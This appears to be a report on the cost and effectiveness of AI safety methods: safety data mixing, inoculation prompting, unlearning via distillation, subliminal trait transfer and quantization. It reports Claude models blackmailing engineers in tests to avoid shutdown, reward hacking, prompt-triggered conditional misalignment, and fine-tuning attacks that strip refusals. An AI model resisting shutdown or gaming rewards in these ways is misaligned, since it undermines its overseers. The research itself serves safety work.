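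### Adding examples to a planned run

The simplest way for safety training to share a fine-tuning run is to mix safety examples with the ordinary ones. If they make up 5% of the final tokens, they use 5% of the run's compute. Choosing the proportion is harder. Mou and colleagues kept 4,000 safety examples and varied the number of ordinary ones from 4,000 to 20,000, so the safety share fell from 50% to 17%. More ordinary data preserved more ability but weakened the safety gain. The source of the ordinary data also mattered, so a ratio that works for one dataset may not work for another.

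Better training examples can reduce the number needed. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a problem in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. At the time, nearly all of the safety training was ordinary chat without agent tools.

The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens of similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. Across three tests, this reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. The team then regenerated the answers with instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its values, and removed those instructions before training. The best version reduced the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens.

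Training on 3 million tokens from a different dataset produced the same result. The dataset consists of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These conversations looked much less like the tests, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

If the model had 100 billion active parameters, training on 3 million tokens would take about 1.5 GPU hours at the efficiency of DeepSeek's pretraining, and training on 85 million would take about 43 hours. Both are trivial amounts for Anthropic, so the main reason to prefer the smaller dataset is the broader improvement it produced. Its quality depended on several rounds of writing. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, bad behaviour rose to 19%. Finding out which steps mattered took many experiments,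 which probably cost far more than the final training.

### Adding safety to the reward

In reinforcement learning, the developer can score each answer for safety as well as for the original task:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda R_{\text{safety}}$$

The weight *λ* sets how much task reward the model should give up for a safer answer. If it is too low, the model learns to ignore safety, and if it is too high, the model may refuse harmless requests. Most of the added compute goes to the judge, which used 2.3% of the run's compute in the earlier example.

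Nearly every answer to a mathematics problem is harmless, so a model learns little from safety scores on those answers. The training run therefore also needs some harmful requests, and answering them takes as much compute per token as the rest of the run. Choosing the requests well can save some of this compute. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model answers each prompt several times, and training reinforces the better answers. If all the answers are equally safe or equally harmful, the model learns nothing from the comparison. *SAVeR²* (2026) describes a method for reasoning models that first fine-tunes the model on safety reasoning, then selects prompts of moderate difficulty, and finally trains on several automatically checkable rewards. It defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance from before safety training, which leaves out refusals of harmless requests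 unless they occur in the reasoning tests.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic improved some existing safety training runs by adding tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to chat exercises, without changing the user's request. The tools were of no use for the task, but the model's behaviour in the blackmail and sabotage tests still improved faster, by a small but significant amount. The change gives the model more tokens to read but doesn't require generating new answers.

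The benefit of earlier training on documents about Claude's principles persisted through reinforcement learning, which is encouraging for the mid-training measures described earlier. However, the reinforcement learning run targeted harmlessness, so it is a weaker test of persistence than a long run that rewards only mathematics or code.

### Asking for the bad habit during training

Rewards often have loopholes, and researchers call exploiting them reward hacking. For example, a model rewarded for passing a few software tests may learn to write code that recognises those tests. Closing every loophole takes a lot of human work. Inoculation prompting instead changes the instructions and leaves the loopholes open.

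Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on coding answers that all cheated by working only on the test provided. They added a request for this behavior to each training prompt, then removed it when using the trained model. The model wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than one trained on the same answers with ordinary prompts. With two of the four wordings of the request, it did better than before training, presumably because the cheating answers still taught it to write code.

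The added sentence requires very little compute. If it adds 20 tokens to each 1,000-token example, fine-tuning takes about 2% more compute, and running the model afterwards takes no more. Wichers and colleagues added such requests to clean data in four settings and found no significant drop in performance on the intended tasks, though in one setting the model became worse at following instructions.

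Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title. They trained GPT-4.1 on answers that were both in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English, often in capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training did less to change the model's general habits. In another experiment, a line describing the model as a "malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three narrow datasets, including one of insecure code, but the model kept the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

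Inoculation also works in some reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost every time with the added instruction and almost never once it was removed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that inoculation reduced the wider misalignment caused by reward hacking. Closing the loopholes also reduced it, while training on synthetic documents beforehand didn't. But a model probably learns little about the task from a run in which it cheats on almost every answer, so inoculation is a poor substitute for a better reward when the developer can build one.

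Finding an effective instruction can take trial and error. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that made the untrained model misbehave more tended to protect it better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four cases. Testing candidates this way needs no training. Still, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made one instruction much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often fail to bring out the unwanted trait at all, possibly because the model refuses. In a LessWrong post, *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, no prompt the writer tried on a realistic set of reward hacks gave a clean improvement. Anthropic's summary of Wichers's work adds that longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

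### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

Inoculation can also leave a model with bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt triggers it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way could pass standard tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the training instruction, sometimes even when the prompt meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when the model learned from its own answers or when the training examples included reasoning. Both conditions are likely in commercial reinforcement learning, where Anthropic has used inoculation.

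Mixing good examples into the training data had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22% of the time when the prompt asked it to format the answer as Python code. For GPT-4.1, the rate with that prompt was 31%.

Extra clean data can strengthen a trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a small model on reward hacks with an inoculation prompt. When tested with that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about the same as before training. After training on a mix with 80% clean examples under a normal prompt, the rate was 16% with the inoculation prompt and unchanged with a normal prompt. They attribute this to the clean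 examples showing the model that the bad behaviour goes with the inoculation prompt and not with coding in general.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a related mixture for a different purpose. It pairs a small set of clean examples with ordinary prompts, to show the model which behaviour to retain, and uses inoculation prompts only for the rest. Given Clarke's result, a developer who uses this mixture should test the model with the inoculation prompt and others like it. These tests take little compute, but writing them requires knowing what was unusual about the training data.

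### How harmless fine-tuning weakens safety

Later fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when none of its examples are harmful. In *Safety Tax*, reasoning training had this effect. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models by researchers at Huawei, also concludes that training after pretraining may systematically weaken safety. A customer who adapts a model to answer insurance questions, for example, can unintentionally make it less safe.

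*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations for why ordinary training can weaken safety. Safety training may mostly affect the first few words of an answer, or depend on a small set of parameters that ordinary training changes. A model may also drift back toward its behavior from pretraining, which involved far more data. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites work in which researchers picked harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations, and found that training on them weakened safety.

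A few examples can be enough to restore safety lost during fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), 10 safety examples reduced attack success to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000, with little loss on most other tasks. Starting the model's answer with "I'm sorry" also restored many refusals without any training, which suggests that fine-tuning had not removed the underlying knowledge of what to refuse.

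If a customer fine-tunes a model on 5,000 examples of 500 tokens each, adding 50 repair examples of the same length increases the training compute by 1%. Testing the result on 1,000 harmful requests, with answers of 500 tokens, would add about 7%, not counting the compute needed to judge the answers. The test therefore uses several times as much compute as the repair, and a company that hosts fine-tuning for customers has to repeat it for every new version. The test also needs to include prompts that resemble the customer's data. In Dubiński's experiments, models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour passed the standard test but still misbehaved when the prompt looked like code.

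A company can also build protection into the customer's fine-tuning run. *SaLoRA* (2025) adds a fixed component that keeps the new LoRA weights from interfering with the features the model uses for safety. *CSULoRA* (2026) edits a LoRA after training. It compares the model before and after its original safety training to estimate which directions are safe, then shrinks the parts of the customer's update that lie outside them. This requires no further training, but it needs both earlier versions of the model, which the original developer has but a customer may not.

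These methods are cheap ways to deal with accidental damage, but a customer who wants to remove the model's refusals can disguise harmful examples so that each one looks harmless to a filter. *Safety Offset Learning* reviews some attacks that do this. If the customer has downloaded the model, the developer can no longer test or repair it.

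## Experiments on distilling a safer model

Developers distil mainly to make a model cheaper to run. DeepSeek's R1 has 37 billion active parameters and needs about 74 billion FLOPs per token, while one of its students has 8 billion parameters and needs about 16 billion. The compute saved can soon exceed the compute used for distillation. NVIDIA's Lightning took about 4.2 × 10²² FLOPs to distil and uses 18 billion fewer FLOPs per token than its teacher, so the saving equals the distillation compute after about 2.3 trillion tokens.

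Changing the teacher's outputs before distillation gives a developer a second chance to decide what the smaller model learns, during a training run the developer was going to pay for anyway.

### Hidden knowledge and fresh parameters

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, began by examining why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then fine-tuned the first model until its predictions on both languages almost exactly matched those of the second, so that, judging by its outputs, it appeared never to have learned Korean. But when the team trained both models on Korean, the first learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random parameters and learned to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

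This suggests that fine-tuning had hidden the first model's knowledge of Korean without removing it from the parameters. A model initialized with random parameters starts without that knowledge.

A developer whose model already knows something dangerous usually has no clean model to imitate, so the team tried using an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher:

1. Fine-tune the original model to suppress the unwanted ability.
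2. Train a new model of the same size, from random parameters, to match the suppressed model's probabilities for each next token.
3. Fine-tune the new model on the unwanted material and measure how quickly the ability returns.

| Setting | Model | Ability to keep | Ability to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 100 million parameters, 2 billion training tokens | English | Korean |
| Arithmetic | 300 million parameters, about 100 million training tokens | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication and division |
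| Weapons proxy | Google's Gemma-2-2B, 2 trillion training tokens | General knowledge (MMLU) | Biology and cybersecurity questions (WMDP) |

In the first two settings, the team tried three unlearning methods. One of them, MaxEnt, trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about unwanted text while predicting other text normally. In the arithmetic setting, it cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to 1%. But it also lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%, and a student would tend to inherit that drop.

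The attacks used about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million tokens of arithmetic. The team repeated each attack at ten learning rates and judged the model by the most successful attempt. With all three unlearning methods, the distilled models relearned more slowly than the models that had only gone through unlearning. Some relearned almost as slowly as the standard of comparison, a model trained on perfectly filtered text. The result was weakest for arithmetic with RMU, which had suppressed multiplication and division less completely than MaxEnt and damaged addition and subtraction more.

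The attack used eight million tokens, far fewer than the 305 million used against the filtered models in Deep Ignorance. But it was larger as a share of the original training text (0.4% compared with 0.06%), so it isn't obvious which test was harder.

### Damaging a model instead of starting again

Training a student from random parameters takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a variant called UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs, in which the student is a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

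$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here *θ* stands for all of a model's parameters and *N* for random noise of the kind used to initialize a new model. *α* controls how much of the old model to discard, and *β* controls the strength of the noise. The student starts as an exact copy of the unlearned model when *α* is 0, and as a new random model when *α* and *β* are both 1. The developer then distils the unlearned model into the student until the student recovers at least 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the abilities the developer wants to keep.

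More damage made the unwanted ability harder to restore, but repairing the student took longer. With *α* at 0.6, the repair used about 35% of the pretraining text in the language setting and 20% in the arithmetic setting. The strength of the noise mattered much less. At its strongest setting, UNDO was about as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered text. It used 60–80% as much compute and needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

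The compute saving may be smaller than it looks, because the team measured compute in training steps, and in each distillation step the teacher also has to process the text. When the teacher and student are the same size, this raises the compute per token from 6*N* to 8*N* FLOPs, where *N* is again the number of parameters. If the steps cover equal amounts of text, distilling for 60–80% as many steps takes about 80–107% as many FLOPs.

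The advantage in labelling also depends on what the method is compared with, because a classifier like the one in Deep Ignorance learns from a small labelled sample and then filters the rest of the text at little cost.

The weapons-proxy test was closer to real use and less successful. The team distilled Gemma-2-2B on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the amount Google used to pretrain it, which took about seven hours on one H200 chip. UNDO made the biology and cybersecurity knowledge harder to restore, but the models scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. Other unlearning methods had a similar trade-off between robustness and general knowledge.

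The team used an *α* of only 0.25 because the model didn't recover from more damage:

| *α* | MMLU after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25%, the same as guessing |

Lee and colleagues attribute the poor recovery to the short distillation run and expect developers with more compute and the original training text to do better. This is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a larger test.

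### What is extra and what is already paid for

If a developer already plans to distil a model into a student with random parameters, unlearning is the only extra step. With a teacher that has 12 billion active parameters, like Lightning's, unlearning on 10 million tokens would use about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, or 0.002% of the compute for Lightning's distillation. The developer would also need staff time and many trial runs to find an unlearning method that suppresses enough without harming useful abilities, and these would probably cost more than the final run.

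Making the teacher can take even less work. *DUET* (2026) gives the teacher an instruction prefix that makes it refuse questions on a subject, then distils those refusals into the student's parameters. The prefix cut the teacher's score on 500 questions from about 40 to 4.5, but an adversarial prompt raised it back to 37.6. The student's score stayed low under the same attack. This is weaker evidence of removal than Lee's, because resisting a prompt is easier than resisting fine-tuning.

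If the developer wasn't already planning to distill the model, doing so adds most of the compute of a training run. Distilling the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 into a new model of the same size, over all 5.5 trillion tokens, would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, a third more than its pretraining. If UNDO needed 35% of the text, as it did for Korean, it would take nearly half as much compute as pretraining. Filtering the corpus before pretraining would have taken far less compute, but a developer can still use unlearning and distillation if it discovers a dangerous ability afterwards.

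The nearly free case also doesn't cover all distillation, because some students start as pretrained models. DeepSeek made R1's students by fine-tuning pretrained Llama and Qwen models, and Lightning descends from NVIDIA's Nano base. Lee's first experiment implies that training such a student to imitate an unlearned teacher would only hide dangerous capabilities the student already had. To get the full benefit, the developer has to start with random parameters or with a base model that never learned the dangerous material.

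Even then, the teacher's parameters probably still contain the knowledge, so the method suits a company that keeps a large model on its own servers and releases a small one for download. The method could also help with compression. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail when a model is stored in 4 bits, but Lee's experiments didn't test whether distillation prevents this.

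### Is UNDO worth its compute?

One commenter on the team's LessWrong post, *distillation robustifies unlearning*, called UNDO's results underwhelming. UNDO used about 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch to close half the gap in robustness between ordinary unlearning and filtered retraining, and the commenter had hoped for something nearer 1%. The commenter argued that at half the compute of retraining, UNDO doesn't save much compared with ordinary distillation from a filtered or unlearned teacher, and that it is less robust and adds risk to an expensive run.

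The researchers agreed that 30% is a lot of compute but replied that developers previously had no way to get partial robustness. They also considered the percentages provisional. In their experiments, full distillation had taken about as much compute as pretraining, while the commenter expected about a tenth as much. The original models may have been trained too briefly, which would make the compute for pretraining look small by comparison. The commenter later accepted that a small UNDO run, using perhaps 10% of the compute needed for retraining, could be a useful trial before a full distillation. That seems a good use for it, because a developer could check whether the unlearning had damaged useful abilities before committing the rest of the compute.

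The commenter also doubted that unlearning adds much beyond filtering. An unlearned teacher may simply give noisy predictions on text it classifies as harmful and normal predictions on everything else. In that case, using a classifier to remove harmful text from the distillation data would have the same effect.

The researchers answered that a teacher's predictions can reveal a fact even when the text is harmless. Suppose a company has data centres in two places and the developer wants the student to learn about only one. When an ordinary teacher predicts a sentence about the permitted location, it will also give the secret location a high probability, and the student will learn it. In a preliminary experiment on simple children's stories, filtering the distillation data failed for this sort of reason, although it worked for Korean.

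An ability suppressed by unlearning can also pass from teacher to student. The team suppressed a small teacher's ability to tell stories involving trees, but its student was still easy to retrain to tell them. Tree stories are harder to separate from other stories than Korean is from English, because trees appear in all kinds of stories. Dangerous biology is probably closer to the tree case, since it shares most of its vocabulary and concepts with ordinary medicine.

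Another suggestion in the discussion was to apply unlearning methods during pretraining, which would avoid a second run. *DETER* (2026) similarly suppresses a subject during pretraining, and compares how hard the subject is to relearn afterward with how hard it is after RMU. One participant recalled that such methods can disrupt a model's general learning, but gave no reference.

### Students that lose their safety training

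Distillation can also make a student less safe than its teacher, because the student learns only from the outputs it is trained on, not from everything the teacher can do. If those outputs include few refusals, the student may learn the teacher's skills without learning to refuse harmful requests.

R1 is the best-known case. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), DeepSeek gave R1 a round of reinforcement learning that included a safety reward model trained on 106,000 labelled prompts. DeepSeek fine-tuned the student models on about 800,000 of R1's answers, without reinforcement learning, and documented no safety training for them. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a distilled R1 model did worse in every safety test than the model it was built from. In Huang's experiments on the safety tax, the R1 student gave harmful answers to about half of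 the harmful requests.

Developers can repair much of this damage afterwards. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes safety training for all of R1's distilled models. The training made them safer, even compared with the stronger of the original models, and had no notable effect on reasoning. This training takes little compute, but developers have to repeat and test it for every distilled model.

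When distillation makes a student less safe, the cause could be the teacher or the extra training. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students more likely to comply with harmful requests, and that the prompt format could make this worse. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) emphasizes the teacher's role more. Jailbreaks succeeded only 3.1% of the time against the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, but notably more often against its students. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so that result alone doesn't show that the students inherited the weakness from the teacher.

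König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, separated the two causes. They weakened a teacher's refusals by shifting its activations away from the direction associated with refusing. The teacher then answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and the team fine-tuned an ordinary copy of the same model on the answers. Another copy learned from the unweakened teacher's answers to the same prompts. The table gives attack success rates on 100 harmful requests:

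| Strength of the shift | Llama-2 7B teacher | Its student | Qwen2.5 7B teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| 0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| 0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

Learning from the unweakened teacher did almost no harm. With the strongest shift, the Llama student took on 32% of its teacher's loss of safety and the Qwen student took on 61%, even though neither had trained on any harmful requests. A developer could therefore check every training example for harmful content and still produce an unsafe student.

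### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher model can even pass on traits through data unrelated to them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this effect subliminal learning. In their basic experiment, they told a teacher that it loved a particular animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that mentioned the trait, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the rest. This student then named the teacher's favourite animal more often. Misaligned behaviour also passed to students through numbers, code and written reasoning.

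van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 number sequences per teacher. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5-7B, weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B. In the most striking case, Qwen named Donald Trump in 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% after training on an ordinary teacher's numbers. Some preferences moved the other way. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 on a measure where guessing scores 0.50, so screening the data is unlikely to help much.

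Cloud's explanation is that when a teacher and student start with the same parameters, training the student to match the teacher's outputs on any text also tends to move the student's parameters toward the teacher's, so the student acquires the trait.

Researchers disagree about how far this extends to ordinary distillation. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect peaked at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the prompt. A Qwen model trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the background instruction matched the one used in training, but in only 13% when they removed it, compared with 9% for the untrained model.

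Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find the effect after full fine-tuning, in a model with 160 million parameters. They also tested whether the teacher and student need a common origin:

| Teacher and student | Runs in which the preference exceeded every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
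| Pythia models with different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

So the effect can occur without a common origin, but a common origin makes it much stronger. This is another reason to start a student from random parameters when the developer can afford it.

Students also picked up the teacher's preferences more consistently, and with less training, from full probabilities than from number sequences. Some developers keep only the teacher's most likely tokens, as NVIDIA did with the top 128, but this does not protect against this transfer. In Tang's tests with a preference for bears, transfer was strongest when the student learned from only the top 5 to 30 tokens.

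Current reasoning models often learn by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, so the student never trains on teacher-written text that could carry hidden signals. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment still passed to students, and more strongly than through fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. An aligned teacher also restored alignment in a misaligned student. A safe teacher is therefore useful even when the distillation data is unrelated to safety.

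These follow-up studies used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and most relied on LoRA. Cloud's team also saw the effect in GPT-4.1, but they trained it through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the training method. No one yet knows how much would pass between two large commercial models during a full distillation run.

### Reducing the transfer

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, propose a fix called liminal training. It adds a penalty when the student's predictions move away from those of the model it started as:

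$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda(t) \times \text{distance from the starting model}$$

The weight *λ* stays at 1 for the first of three passes over the data, then falls steadily to 0. The team tested this on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using mathematics solutions written by teacher models with a favourite animal. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of naming that animal by 3.32 percentage points on average, and liminal training raised it by 0.85. Mathematics performance improved by an average of 22.2 points with liminal training and 23.0 with ordinary fine-tuning, but the difference was larger for Llama-3-8B, which gained 7.3 points less with liminal training. Rewording the prompts and freezing some layers both worked less consistently.

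The penalty requires the starting model to process the same text, which adds about 2*N* FLOPs per token to the usual 6*N* and so increases fine-tuning compute by a third. That is manageable for a short run but substantial for a distillation on a trillion tokens. The method also makes sense only if the starting model is worth staying close to, so it doesn't suit a student with random parameters.

Other fixes need information or data that a developer may not have. One is to ignore the few tokens on which teachers with different traits would make different predictions, but finding those tokens requires some idea of which trait to look for. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes another, which compares several datasets for the same task. It can keep a trait out of the answers if only a minority of the datasets carry it, but it doesn't stop a model from learning the trait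 from any one of them.

Developers therefore still need to test the student's behaviour. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students learned unsafe behaviour from an unsafe agent despite keyword filtering and a separate auditor. Their scores on general knowledge, science and mathematics stayed within about three points of the baseline. They mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions, but tended to choose destructive actions when instructions were ambiguous. A safety test that spelled out the rules could easily have missed this behaviour.

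## Tests of safety before and after quantization

Developers often run safety tests on a model stored at 16 bits per number, while many users get a copy quantized to 8 or 4 bits. Most developers would quantize just to save memory and generate more text per chip. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the weights of its 501-billion-parameter Beam model take up 934 GiB at 16 bits and about 274 GiB in the 4-bit version, which produced six times as much text per chip in one of the company's tests.

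### Rounding four weights

Suppose a group of weights is −0.80, 0.33, 0.12 and 0.04. A simple 4-bit scheme stores each one as a whole number from −8 to 7, with one step size Δ for the whole group. For *N* bits,

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}, \qquad Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \text{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right)$$

The largest weight here is 0.80 in absolute value, so the 4-bit step is 0.80/8 = 0.1. The 8-bit step is sixteen times smaller.

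| Original weight | Number stored at 4 bits | Value used at 4 bits | Value used at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −8 | −0.80 | −0.800 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.331 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.119 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.038 |

Post-training quantization applies this kind of rounding to a finished model. The simplest methods need only the weights. Others also run calibration text through the model and choose the rounding that changes its outputs least. Quantization-aware training instead trains the model further with the rounding in place, so that the model can adapt to it.

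Reflection AI used plain rounding for its 8-bit version, with no calibration text. For the 4-bit version, it ran 32.8 million tokens, mostly from software-engineering sessions, through the model. This took about six hours on eight chips and, by the rule of thumb for a forward pass, about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or 0.00005% of Beam's pretraining compute.

### Safety at 8 and 4 bits

Beam's safety scores hardly changed when it was quantized. It refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 89.7% at 8 bits and 88.5% at 4 bits, and it complied with 81.5%, 81.6% and 82.1% of harmless requests, respectively. But the 4-bit compression was mild, because Reflection AI rounded only the model's experts (blocks of which only some run for each token) and left the attention layers at 16 bits.

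Results for small models are much less consistent. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared original and quantized versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. None of the 8-bit versions changed significantly. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. Qwen2.5-3B became less safe in a different test, in which Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. An automated judge found harmful content in 24.2% of its answers, up from 18.0%. The third model, a version of Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

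Other studies of 4-bit models disagree in the same way. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), Qwen3-4B complied with 35.9% of harmful prompts at 16 bits and 44.1% at 4 bits. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025), human raters judged a Llama model almost as safe after one 4-bit method (a drop of less than 0.5%), but less safe after a 2-bit method. Model size may explain part of the difference. In *MOMAT* (2026), quantizing Llama 2 to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations changed attack success by 2 points or less in the 13-billion-parameter model, but the 7-billion-parameter model was much more susceptible.

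Averages can also hide large changes in individual models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the small models it tested refused an average of 18.6% of harmless prompts at 16 bits, 19.6% at 8 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. Yet at 4 bits, the refusal rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The largest change at 8 bits was 3.6 points.

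A developer can't rely on ordinary quality scores to detect safety problems caused by quantization. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models with at most about 7 billion parameters. Eleven combinations used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. In seven of those, the main quality score improved or stayed within 2 points of the original, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst case was Llama-3.2-1B with GPTQ. In GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, versions with about 5 to 8 bits per weight stayed within 3 points of the original refusal rate.

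Safety results can differ even between studies that use the same quantization method. Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B had a refusal rate on harmful requests 23 points lower than the original's, while Kaya's AWQ version of the same model showed no significant change on jailbreak prompts. The studies used different prompts and software, and either could explain the gap.

Kaya also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect as 4-bit rounding. In one test, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among nearby weights, and in another, replaced them with random noise. On average, neither changed the models' behaviour much. Reversing the sign of every error seemed to reverse the change in behaviour, and doubling the errors roughly doubled it. So the effect depends on the pattern of errors, which differs between methods, settings and models. Adding half of the real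 errors to Llama-3.2-3B made it 5.8 points less compliant with jailbreaks and barely changed its predictions on ordinary text.

There is fairly good evidence that 8-bit compression does little harm, but not all studies agree. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a simple attack on Llama 2 7B, sampling its answers with unusual settings. With one setting, the attack success rate was 25.1% for the original model, 39.1% for an 8-bit AWQ version and 42.4% for a 4-bit one. Ordinary tests might have missed this difference.

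### Damage from fine-tuning during quantization

Some quantization methods include fine-tuning, which can itself weaken refusals. Chen and colleagues compared three such methods on Llama 2 7B, which had an attack success rate of 0.3% before quantization. They used harmless training data from ordinary conversations and a harmful set of only ten examples.

| Method | 8 bits, harmless data | 4 bits, harmless data | 4 bits, harmful data |
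|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM (rounding, then fine-tuning) | 17.1% | 18.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT (training all parameters with rounding) | 15.1% | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA (training a low-rank addition) | 41.7% | 42.3% | 85.3% |

The fine-tuning probably caused most of the increases, although Chen and colleagues attribute them to quantization. Attack success was nearly the same at 8 bits as at 4. If fine-tuning is the main cause, using more bits would help little, and it would be better to add safety examples to the training data or choose a method without fine-tuning. The last column also shows why developers need to check the data they use for this step, even when there is very little of it.

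### How rounding restores unlearned knowledge

Quantization can also reverse unlearning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, trained models to forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. When the unlearning method also tried to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits made little difference.

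For one method applied to the novels, the table gives scores for reproducing the text word for word:

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | Not reported | 13.6 |

In this case, rounding raised the share of knowledge retained from 13% to 89%, measured against the original model's score at the same precision. Rounding did not raise the score of the model trained without the novels, because that model had no hidden knowledge of them to recover. Removing dangerous text before training should avoid the problem for the same reason.

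The four weights from the earlier example show why this happens. Suppose unlearning changes 0.33 to 0.31. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.30, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they become 0.331 and 0.313, and most of the change survives. A small change can still matter at 4 bits if it crosses a rounding boundary, as when 0.36 becomes 0.34 and the rounded value drops from 0.4 to 0.3. But if the changes are typically a hundredth of a step, only about one weight in a hundred gets a different rounded value. The quantized model is then almost the same as if the developer had skipped unlearning.

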